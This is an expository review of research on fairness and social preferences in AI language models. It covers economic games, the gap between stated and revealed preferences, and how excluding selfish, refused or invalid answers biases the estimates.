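In the follow-up, 300 human and 300 AI spectators each decide for two pairs, one where luck determined who earned $4 and one where performance did. They can leave the division at $4 and nothing or change it to $2 each. Their two choices show whether they are egalitarian, libertarian or meritocratic. Paoli plans to report the choices separately for human and AI spectators, and the study is due to end in March 2027.

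The binary choice will misclassify some views because it doesn't allow small transfers, such as the dollar or two that many of the MBA students in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* moved after a coin flip. The registration describes 300 "independent artificial agents" without naming a model. If they are all the same model with the same prompt, a 60/40 split between two ideals would reflect variation in one system's answers rather than disagreement among spectators.

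### Efficiency here, equality there

Models look egalitarian when they split money and efficient when they allocate goods. The simplest explanation is that the money games usually have a fixed total, so a concern for efficiency can't affect the choice as it can with goods.

A single utility function can therefore produce both results. One example is a CES chooser who gives two other people equal weight and has ρ = −0.35, the value for Andreoni and Miller's "weakly Rawlsian" group. This chooser dislikes inequality and splits a fixed sum evenly, but in the three-item example picks 80 and 40 over 45 and 65, because the larger total outweighs the larger gap. Any CES chooser with equal weights and ρ of −1 or above makes the same choice. No CES chooser who gives both people positive weight would pick the equal division of 35 each, since another allocation gives both people more.

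Whether the model has a stake seems to matter less. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also leaned towards the larger total in Horton and colleagues' dictator games, where they had a stake. Hosseini and Khanna tested this directly by making the model one of the recipients. The models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up value to help others, with no consistent pattern, while people's choices hardly changed.

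The kind of good also affects what "equal" means. Money is split equally when each person gets the same amount, such as $50, but to equalise the value of different items a model has to add up each person's valuations. In Hosseini and Khanna's study, when everyone valued the items identically, the allocator could have used the money to compensate whoever got the less valuable ones. All the models except GPT-4o divided the money equally instead, which left the outcome unequal. They seem to have followed the simpler idea of equality, and this looks like the same tendency that produces even splits in dictator games.

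The menu results show that the format of the answer matters too. A dictator game with a fixed sum has an obvious equal split, whereas in the goods problems a model usually has to search for one. Researchers could remove most of these differences by having a model divide money between two workers, once when moving a dollar is free and once when half of it is lost. They could run each version with a menu and with an open answer. If the model equalised the payoffs when redistribution was free but not when it was costly, in both formats, that would be good evidence of a concern for efficiency. Almás and colleagues have already collected human answers to both versions, so the model could easily be compared with people.

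## Whether AI systems act on the fairness values they state

Most of the stated and revealed preferences described so far come from different models, so they can't show whether any one model follows the principles it endorses. A few studies have measured both in the same model. They usually find a gap between them, but its size depends on the method, and it has several possible causes.

The rating scale alone can create a gap between how altruistic models say they are and how they choose. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that 24 models rated their own altruism at 5.65 out of 7 on average and chose the altruistic option in 65.6% of forced choices. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that rating is 77.5%, about 12 points higher than the share of altruistic choices. But a rating of 5.65 doesn't imply that a model should choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. A more informative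 test would be whether the models with the highest self-ratings also made the most altruistic choices.

### General principles and concrete cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, avoided this problem by measuring support for the same principle in two ways. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, including five about equality and fairness, such as whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute. They asked each question in its original form and in ten paraphrases, and counted how often each model favoured each principle. GPT-4.1 supported pay by contribution in 10 of the 11 versions.

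They then described concrete situations with two possible answers, each matched to one of the competing principles. The deviation score is the difference between the two rates of support. If a model favours a principle in 9 of 11 general answers (82%) and 5 of 10 concrete ones (50%), the score is 0.32. The averages were:

| Type of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
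| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Both models deviated least on fairness, and even those scores may be mostly noise. The five fairness questions had only 23 concrete situations in total, fewer than five each on average. Suppose that in each answer, general or concrete, a model had an 80% chance of favouring the same principle. With 11 general answers and five concrete ones, chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.17.

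Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For fairness, it was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Gemini. They interpret this difference as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, and the divergence becomes very large when the general answers are nearly unanimous. If all 11 general answers favour a principle and four of the five concrete answers do, the divergence is 0.38 with the small constant the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant a thousand times smaller, it would be 0.98.

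Some of the concrete situations also don't test the principle. In one about pay, a colleague who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses. The model must choose whether his reason is that performance is hard to measure or that he wants more money. GPT-4.1 chose money. When the prompt made "you" the weaker performer, it chose the difficulty of measuring performance, and the researchers counted this as a departure from pay by contribution. The change may reveal a bias towards whoever the prompt calls "you", but a model could give both answers and still pay everyone by contribution, because the question is about someone's motive rather than what bonus is fair.

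Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't appear in the table because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, which was too many to identify the principles it favoured. It did, however, choose between the options in concrete situations.

### A model of preferences and mistakes

Actions can also depart from values because the chooser makes mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both together. Their Preference-Behavior Model starts with a utility function, where x is the chooser's payoff, y is the other player's, and z is an environmental outcome:

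U = M[(1 − A)x + Ay] − I·|x − y| + E·z

M is the weight on money, I the weight on inequality and E the weight on the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and I is negative for someone who prefers more inequality. A is altruism, the share of the money weight that goes to the other player's payoff. At A = 0 the chooser values only their own money, and at A = 0.5 they value both payoffs equally. The formula doesn't account for how the players got the money, so it can't represent a liberal egalitarian or a libertarian.

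The researchers used three social dilemmas, games in which players' individual interests can conflict with what is best for the group. In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player, and the other player contributes 5. If this is the last round and the environment isn't affected, the model faces these choices, among others:

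| Tokens contributed | Model gets | Other player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

A chooser that puts no weight on inequality contributes everything if A is above one third and nothing if it is below. A chooser with A = 0.5 contributes only 5 tokens if it weights inequality more than a sixth as heavily as money.

In the collective-risk dilemma, players who contribute too little together may lose some of the money they kept. In the common-pool dilemma, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. Five further parameters describe how a chooser might depart from the best action:

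- discounting, which gives less weight to later rounds;
- short planning, the chance that the chooser considers only the current round;
- precision, which measures how reliably the chooser picks higher-scoring actions;
- repetition, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action;
- lapses, the chance of picking one of the 11 possible actions at random.

If S is the chance of short planning and L the chance of a lapse, the probability of an action is:

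P = (1 − L)[(1 − S)P(long) + S·P(short)] + L/11

P(long) is its probability when the chooser considers all the remaining rounds, and P(short) is its probability when the chooser considers only the current one. Discounting affects only P(long), while precision and repetition affect both.

These parameters matter because the same values can lead to different actions. Suppose the other player normally contributes 10 tokens but gives nothing in the round after any contribution below 5. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes 5, because this costs 2 tokens now and avoids losing 8 in the next round. A selfish player who considers only the current round contributes nothing. An analysis that ignored planning would make the first player look kinder than the second.

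### Generous on tests, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They first gave each model 15 preference tests with 220 decisions in total. Six tests involved dividing tokens with a passive recipient, including the slider task that measures social value orientation, and nine concerned the environment. In these tests the models make choices rather than state principles, so strictly speaking, the study compares two kinds of revealed preference. Still, researchers often use such tests to measure a model's social preferences.

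Each model then played each dilemma 1,400 times, across 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. The other player followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

Without any instruction about what to value, all three models had an altruism parameter of about 0.5 on the tests and close to 0 in every dilemma. In the public goods example, a model with the test value would contribute 10 tokens, while one with the game value would contribute none. The environmental weights also fell, and the inequality weight was near zero in both settings. The models thus showed concern for the total payoff rather than for equality on the tests, and this concern largely disappeared in the games.

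Planning several rounds ahead can't explain the difference, because it appeared in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In that round, the models earned more for themselves than the researchers predicted from the test results, in all nine combinations of model and dilemma. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

Other differences between the tests and the games could still have contributed. The utility function has no term for reciprocity, so a model that punished an uncooperative player would look selfish. A partner that follows a disclosed rule may look more like a computer program than a person who needs the tokens. Each game was described in only one wording, although small changes in wording have large effects in dictator games.

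### What carries over between games

The researchers then gave the models 24 personas. One had no priorities, and the other 23 had different ones, such as caring only about one's own payoff or balancing equality against the environment. These 23 had target weights, which the researchers compared with the weights they estimated from the models' choices. The correlations between targets and estimates were 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 on the preference tests.

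The models followed extreme instructions closely. In the games, average altruism was 0.05 for personas with a target of 0 and 0.93 for those with a target of 1. The models responded less to differences in degree. Personas with money weights of one third and one half produced almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. The results also depended on the game. A persona that cared only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

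To test whether preferences carry over between dilemmas, Abels and colleagues used all the parameters estimated in one dilemma to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who had the persona's target weights and almost never made mistakes. The parameters from the other dilemma predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the ideal player in 15 of 18 comparisons. They also assigned higher probabilities to the actual choices in all 18, but this is weaker evidence because the ideal player gave almost no probability to any action except the best one.

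In these results, a model given a persona behaves somewhat consistently across games, but this doesn't show that the model has stable values of its own, because the same instructions were in the prompt both times. The best evidence for stable behaviour without instructions is that altruism was close to zero in all three dilemmas.

The preference tests also did better on altruism than the overall result suggests. For Gemma and Qwen, differences in altruism between personas on the tests closely matched those in the games. The tests were clearly worse than results from another game mainly for the weights on money and the environment. So the tests could show which persona was more generous, even though they greatly overestimated how generous the models would be without a persona.

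### Giving a model a person's social values

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could turn a person's choices on the slider task into behaviour in a game. They used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either take most of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. On the first turn, the first player can take 30 points and leave 10 for the other. If both keep passing until the sixth turn, the second player can take 180 and leave 60. Both then get more than if the first player had taken immediately, but a player who passes risks the other taking next. If the second player also passes on the sixth turn, both get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

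The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning turned off. Without further instructions, the models behaved very differently from one another and from people. In the version with an equal split at the end, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4 always took the pot from the third turn on.

The researchers then gave each model 56 sets of slider choices that real participants had made. The prompt told the model either that it had made these choices itself and must act accordingly, or that it should predict what the participant would do. The researchers weighted the results by how common each set of choices was among the participants. They measured the average gap between how often the models and people took the pot at each turn:

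| Version of the game | Gap without slider choices | Gap with slider choices | Average reduction across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing at the end | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Both get half at the end | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

More prosocial slider choices generally made the models less likely to take the pot, as they do with people. The only exception was the last turn of the version where passing left both players with nothing, so taking the pot was better for both.

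Even so, the models often matched people poorly. A player that chose at random was closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models in the version that ends with nothing, and closer than three in the version that ends with an equal split. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely in the equal-split version, but it had less than a 23% chance of passing a test of whether it understood the game. Its close match is therefore weak evidence that it worked out what someone with those values would do.

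Averaging over 56 sets of choices may also explain part of the improvement. A model that always takes the pot is far from the human average, and mixing in some runs where it passes will usually bring its average closer. A stronger test would check whether one participant's slider choices help a model predict that participant's moves.

When Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider task without any human choices, the results had no detectable relationship with how the models played by default. GPT-5.4's answers changed from self-interested to prosocial when it was prompted to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own, and reversing the order of the options also changed its score. A model can therefore use a description of someone's social values without reliably showing such values itself.

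Giving a model its own stated values seems to work less well. *Mind the Gap* put each model's ranking of 16 values in its prompt, then asked it to choose in moral dilemmas. This rarely made the choices match the ranking more closely, and Claude models consistently matched it less. The task may be harder because the model has to apply 16 priorities at once. The paper cites earlier work in which this method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

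### Three explanations for a gap

A model may endorse fairness simply because that is the conventional answer to a question about fairness. In that case, its choices could be consistent with one another but not with its statements. The results of Abels and colleagues fit this pattern reasonably well, since the models looked generous on the tests and selfish in all three dilemmas. To call a model's statements insincere, researchers would also need evidence that it holds a different view and conceals it, and none of these studies provides that.

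*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that models ranked outcomes coherently when comparing them in pairs, but didn't do better work when offered an outcome they had ranked highly. The test was sensitive enough to detect the effects of other cues in the prompt, so the result suggests that the rankings don't motivate effort. The implications for fairness are less clear, because someone can sincerely prefer an equal division without working harder to bring it about.

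Alternatively, a model may value what it says it values but fail to find the action that achieves it. This seems to have happened when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely produced equal allocations of goods themselves but often chose them from a menu. Mistakes can also make a model look more generous than it is. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. A sender could give points to a receiver, who got three times as many and could return some. The models exchanged points in a one-round game even when the prompt told them to be selfish. A selfish receiver would return nothing, and a selfish sender who expected this would send nothing. The models' responses to the other player's actions and to changes in the rules seemed largely random.

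Alternatively, the model may have no stable preference for its choices to contradict. The changes in GPT-5.4's slider scores are one sign of this, and *Mind the Gap* provides another. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose between values in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer the general questions neutrally, and the ranking excluded those neutral answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Many of the forced answers had apparently expressed no firm preference. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, though, because some models made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

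### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by presenting identical payoffs in two ways. In the last round of the public goods example, a model could either choose how many tokens to contribute or pick from a list of the resulting payoffs: 14 and 8, 12 and 12, or 10 and 16. The researchers would also ask it to calculate the payoffs in the game, and would repeat everything with different wordings and orders. Suppose the model says that both players' payoffs matter equally, but contributes nothing in the game. The explanations then predict different results:

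| Explanation | Calculating the payoffs | Choosing from the list | Changing the wording or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional statement | Correct | Still takes 14 and 8 | Little effect on choices |
| Planning error | Often wrong | Takes 10 and 16 | Little effect on choices from the list |
| No stable preference | Could be right or wrong | No consistent choice | Changes choices as much as switching between list and game |

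A model might also calculate correctly, consistently choose 10 and 16 from the list, and still contribute nothing in the game. That would suggest that it applies different standards in the two settings, perhaps because it treats a game as a contest. This could explain the results of Abels and colleagues, since most of their preference tests listed the payoffs while the games required the models to work them out. But the payoffs and the other player also differed between the tests and the games, so their comparison can't show whether this explanation is correct.

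The researchers would also need to keep the selfish answers in both versions, because dropping them would hide much of the gap between the model's statement and its behaviour.

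## Which answers AI studies leave out, and what that changes

No published study seems to have estimated an AI system's fairness values both with and without its selfish answers, though a little-known one may exist. The size of the bias in AI data is therefore unknown. But some researchers report which answers they left out, and a few give enough figures to work out how those answers could have changed the results.

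### What the game studies keep and drop

Researchers who run money games with AI models usually keep selfish answers and drop the ones they can't read. In the dictator games that Einwiller and colleagues ran, each model first answered in its own words, then converted its answer into a record of how much it had kept and given, or marked it as a refusal. The researchers removed refusals and records with an invalid format or invalid amounts. They report up to 100 observations per setting, but not how many remained after these removals.

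A filter like this could make a model look more selfish. Some of the sums had 10 or 20 decimal places. A model has to halve such a sum correctly to split it evenly, but only has to copy it to keep it all. If the filter rejected amounts that didn't add up, it probably removed even splits more often than selfish answers. Araujo and Uhlig also discarded answers that didn't add up in their ultimatum games, although the risk is smaller with round sums such as $10.

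Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, limited GPT-4o to 20 characters per answer and excluded the 3.2% of answers that were in the wrong format, such as those that began with reasoning. They kept the selfish choices, and their results show how excluding them would have changed the estimates.

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. After the first player has cooperated, the second can also cooperate or take a larger payoff at the first player's expense. GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. If researchers dropped every choice of the larger payoff, both rates would be 100%.

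Exclusion would also hide how people respond to the number of points they give up by cooperating, because it would raise all four cooperation rates below to 100%. When the second player had to give up 45 points to cooperate, 15% of people did, compared with 50% when the player had to give up 5. GPT-4o's rates were 90% and 98%.

The same exclusion would distort the guilt parameter. In the version where cooperating means giving up 45 points, a player who takes the larger payoff ends up 80 points ahead. Leaving aside noise and other motives, only someone with a guilt parameter above 45/80, or 0.56, would cooperate. The average among the people who remained would be above 0.56, compared with the estimate of 0.24 that Lu and colleagues cite for everyone. Their estimate for GPT-4o is 0.61, so the exclusion could hide a large difference between people and the model. They caution that these parameters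 only summarise the model's behaviour and don't recover its true preferences, partly because its answers varied so little.

Lu and colleagues tested two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated except when they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. Excluding responses would leave too few of these models' choices to analyse.

In *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 answers from GPT-4o for each of six dictator games by Charness and Rabin. They also built AI agents with three adjustable traits: self-interest, efficiency and inequality aversion. A design like this uses selfish choices to set the strength of self-interest, so researchers have no reason to exclude those choices.

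A selfish model can also drop out for technical reasons, as Gemma 3 did when Cook and colleagues estimated guilt. Eight of the nine remaining models had guilt estimates above the human average, but Gemma 3 was the most selfish of the ten.

### Zeros, refusals and invalid answers

Researchers can remove selfish answers without meaning to. One team gave AI models a virtual version of the Global Preference Survey, which had measured traits such as patience, trust and altruism in about 80,000 people across 76 countries. The models answered as personas based on those people. In one question, they rated from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return.

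In the first round, with GPT-4o-mini in August 2024, a programming error made the script treat 0 as a missing answer to questions of this kind and repeat the question until the model gave a number other than 0. The researchers corrected the error for later rounds.

Replacing a 0 by asking again is harder to detect than ordinary exclusion because the number of answers stays the same. Suppose a persona answers 0 in 20% of tries and averages 6 in the others. Its true average is 4.8, but the script would record 6. A persona that answered 0 in 19 of 20 tries would still enter the data, represented only by its one nonzero answer. The error did not affect another altruism question, about how much of an unexpected sum to donate, so comparing GPT-4o-mini's answers to the two questions could help show whether the error mattered.

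Refusals raise a different problem because models tend to refuse particular topics. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 53 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. They scored how close each model's most common answer to a question was to the answers of 50,116 people, where 1 is a perfect match. For the main analysis, they left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were also among the questions people skipped most often.

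The researchers published scores for both sets of questions. The table shows seven of the ten models:

| Model | Refusal rate | Score, all questions | Score after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high reasoning) | 11.2% | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
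| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.717 | 0.708 |

This is the closest available comparison of estimates with and without excluded material, though it covers general values, and the excluded material was whole questions rather than selfish answers. The estimates changed little, by at most 0.03. The six highest-scoring models stayed in the same order, and GPT-5.2 rose from ninth to seventh.

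The scores of the two Claude models in the table change little, partly because of how they are calculated. Sonnet 4.5 never answered seven of the 53 questions, so its first score already excluded them. Neither score measures how closely the model would match people on the questions it refused.

Taking the most common answer also discards information. About a quarter of DeepSeek V4's answers differed from its most common answer to the same question. In the earlier example of 100 runs, this method would count the model as choosing equality and ignore the other 55 runs, including the 40 selfish ones. Wightman and colleagues also ran analyses that took this variation into account, and these supported their results.

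Base models, which are trained only to continue text, give invalid answers far more often than models also trained to follow instructions. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and six tuned ones from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The models rated descriptions of people whose characteristics varied systematically. In one task, they rated the fairness of a worker's pay from −5 (unfairly low) to 5 (unfairly high).

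Across the four tasks, 6.7% to 77.4% of the base models' answers were invalid, compared with 0% to 13.7% for the tuned models and less than 1% for people. The researchers excluded all invalid answers, many of which ignored the format or listed several options. A few of the tuned models' invalid answers were refusals, which the researchers did not count separately.

In the pay task, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave 62.6% invalid answers. With so many missing, its true average rating could be anywhere within a range 6.3 points wide, on a scale that spans 10 points. We can also learn little about fairness from the valid answers, because raising monthly pay from €4,800 to €13,600 moved people's ratings about 3 points towards "unfairly high" but this model's ratings by 0.00.

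For tuned models, bounds can show which findings hold whatever the excluded answers were and which might not. The next table applies these bounds to three results for the tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They are calculated from the published figures and assume that invalid answers were equally common in the groups compared.

| Comparison | Reported difference | Invalid answers | Possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
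| Women's pay compared with men's | −0.46 | 3.6% | −0.80 to −0.08 |
| Turkish workers' pay compared with German workers' | 0.12 | 3.6% | −0.24 to 0.48 |
| Social closeness to a cleaner compared with someone out of work | −0.48 | 13.7% | −1.24 to 0.41 |

The model rated women's pay as more unfairly low than men's, and no pattern in the missing answers could reverse that result, but the other two results could reverse. In the third row, the model rated itself less close to cleaners than to people out of work, whereas human participants felt closer to cleaners. To reverse the model's result, the missing answers would have to favour cleaners by about 3 points on a seven-point scale. That seems unlikely if the answers were invalid because of formatting, but more plausible if the model refused mainly when it would have given a harsh rating. Counting refusals separately for each group would help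 distinguish these cases.

### Zero and negative weights

Researchers who fit a social weight to each respondent's choices may be tempted to drop anyone whose weight is zero or negative. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports how many such weights were found in an experiment with 800 paired agents. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold about risk. Each member of a pair chose one of nine numbered locations, where higher numbers meant larger rewards but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their two choices and received the same payoff.

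The weight ranges from −1 to 1. An agent with a weight of 1 goes where it expects its partner to go, and one with a weight of 0 ignores its partner. The results were:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Exactly zero | 17.1% | 4.6% |
| Negative | 24.6% | 17.7% |

In this game, a negative weight describes a self-interested strategy, though it sounds like spite. Suppose an agent prefers location 4 and expects its partner to choose 6. The agent can bring the midpoint to 4 by choosing 2, which is what an agent with a weight of −1 does. Stanley and colleagues excluded people with negative weights, but the same rule here would remove the agents that tried hardest to get their own way.

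Dropping every weight of zero or below would raise both averages and could hide the difference between agents and people. Okada and colleagues don't report the average negative weight. If it were −0.3 in both groups, the averages after exclusion would be 0.49 for agents and 0.51 for people, and the gap would shrink from 0.13 to about 0.02.

Even if a study keeps all the weights, they may not measure concern for the partner. The average weight was 0.39 when a cautious agent played a neutral one, but 0.00 when a bold agent played a neutral one, although all the agents used the same model and their instructions differed only in attitude to risk. A weight near zero may also be uncertain, because most weights predict nearly the same choice when an agent expects its partner to choose the location the agent itself prefers.

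Other parameters often reached the limits the researchers had set. The risk parameter was at its maximum for 29.1% of agents, compared with 4.7% of people. When an estimate is at a limit, the best-fitting value could lie beyond it, as with a decision to keep everything. Okada and colleagues report how often the risk and learning parameters were at their limits, but not how many social weights were at −1 or 1.

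### When the wording changes how often a model is selfish

In a study with people, researchers can usually give everyone the same instructions. With AI models, they often compare several wordings, and the share of selfish answers can change with each. Exclusion can then create a difference between prompts or hide one. Suppose researchers run the earlier game, where the recipient gets three units for each one passed, 100 times under each of three wordings:

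| Wording | Keeps everything | Equal payoffs | Largest total | Equality after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| C | 80 | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The model chooses equality equally often under wordings A and B, but excluding responses makes it look much more egalitarian under A. Exclusion also makes the results for A and C look identical, even though the model chooses equality three times as often under A. If the researchers combine all three wordings, exclusion gives the wordings unequal influence, because B supplies 90 of the 170 remaining answers and C only 20.

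Excluding zero offers could also hide a difference in Cook and colleagues' data, in which Llama 4 Maverick offered the user far more on average than it offered a fictional Player B. If every offer was exactly zero or half, the average without the zeros would be half for both recipients, and the apparent preference for the user would disappear.

The problem is most obvious when researchers change the wording to make a model more or less selfish. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two versions of a dictator game that differ only in whether they describe the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. If the word "selfish" mainly leads the model to give nothing, dropping answers that give nothing would remove most of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

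### Dropping runs from a single model

Suppose 30 people in a dictator game give nothing and 70 give 50 units each. The average gift is 35 units, but it rises to 50 if researchers exclude the people who gave nothing. The higher average is correct for the 70 people who shared in that game, but it is a poor estimate for the whole group.

Now suppose one model gives nothing in 30 runs and 50 units in the other 70. The average is again 35 with every run included and 50 without the zeros, but all the answers now come from one model instead of two groups of respondents. Exclusion has removed the lower part of that model's distribution of answers, which statisticians call truncation. A user who gives the model the same prompt will still get nothing about 30% of the time, and can't choose to get only the runs in which it shares.

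Truncation can also make more random answers look more generous. Suppose a model gives 20 units every time at a low temperature. At a higher temperature, it gives nothing in half its runs and 40 units in the other half. The average gift is 20 in both cases, but excluding the zeros raises the second average to 40, so researchers might conclude that a higher temperature makes the model twice as generous.

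The same mistake affects estimates of guilt. In an earlier example, a model with a guilt parameter of 0.4 split evenly in 40% of runs only because of noise. If researchers kept just those runs and ignored the noise, they would conclude that the parameter was at least 0.5.

A rule that drops zeros but keeps every other amount is also arbitrary, because it excludes a model that gives nothing but keeps one that gives 1 unit out of 100. Small changes in a prompt could move many answers between 0 and 1, and so change which ones are counted, without changing the model's behaviour in any important way.

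### What to report

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by reporting a little more. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established standard.

Researchers should first save every attempt, including those they repeat, and record why they set any answer aside. For each model and each wording, they should count refusals, unreadable answers, answers that list several options and selfish answers separately. They should also check the program that reads the answers. Wightman and colleagues labelled 127 of the less straightforward answers by hand and found that their program had read 97.6% of them correctly. The check should include answers of 0, so that a selfish answer isn't recorded as missing.

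They should then report the estimates with and without the excluded answers. Suppose the 100 runs from the original example were the valid answers from 120 attempts, of which 8 ended in refusals and 12 in unreadable answers. Forty of the valid answers were selfish, 45 chose equality and 15 chose the largest total. The results would be:

| Answers included | Share choosing equality | Bounds on the share with an egalitarian ideal |
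|---|---|---|
| All 120 attempts | 37.5% | 37.5% to 87.5% |
| The 100 valid answers | 45% | 45% to 85% |
| The 60 answers that shared something | 75% | Not applicable |

The bounds in the first row assume that a model has a fairness ideal even when it refuses or gives an unreadable answer. But it might refuse because it has no view, so the second row is also useful. Researchers who compare wordings should calculate the bounds for each one. They can also repeat the analysis with different subsets of the wordings to show how much the results depend on which ones they chose.

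Finally, researchers should repeat the same prompts with the model as a spectator, changing only who receives the money. In this example, person A would start with 100 units, and person B would get three units for each one the model moved from A to B. If the model applies the same ideal in both roles, researchers can use these runs to estimate the ideals behind the selfish answers, as described earlier.

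The spectator runs can also show whether some selfish answers might have followed a principle. Suppose the model leaves all 100 units with person A in 10% of spectator runs. It gains nothing from this, so it may be following a libertarian rule that people keep what they were first given. Up to 10 of the 40 selfish answers in the original game could then reflect that rule rather than self-interest. Researchers who excluded all 40 would remove every answer that might reveal the rule.
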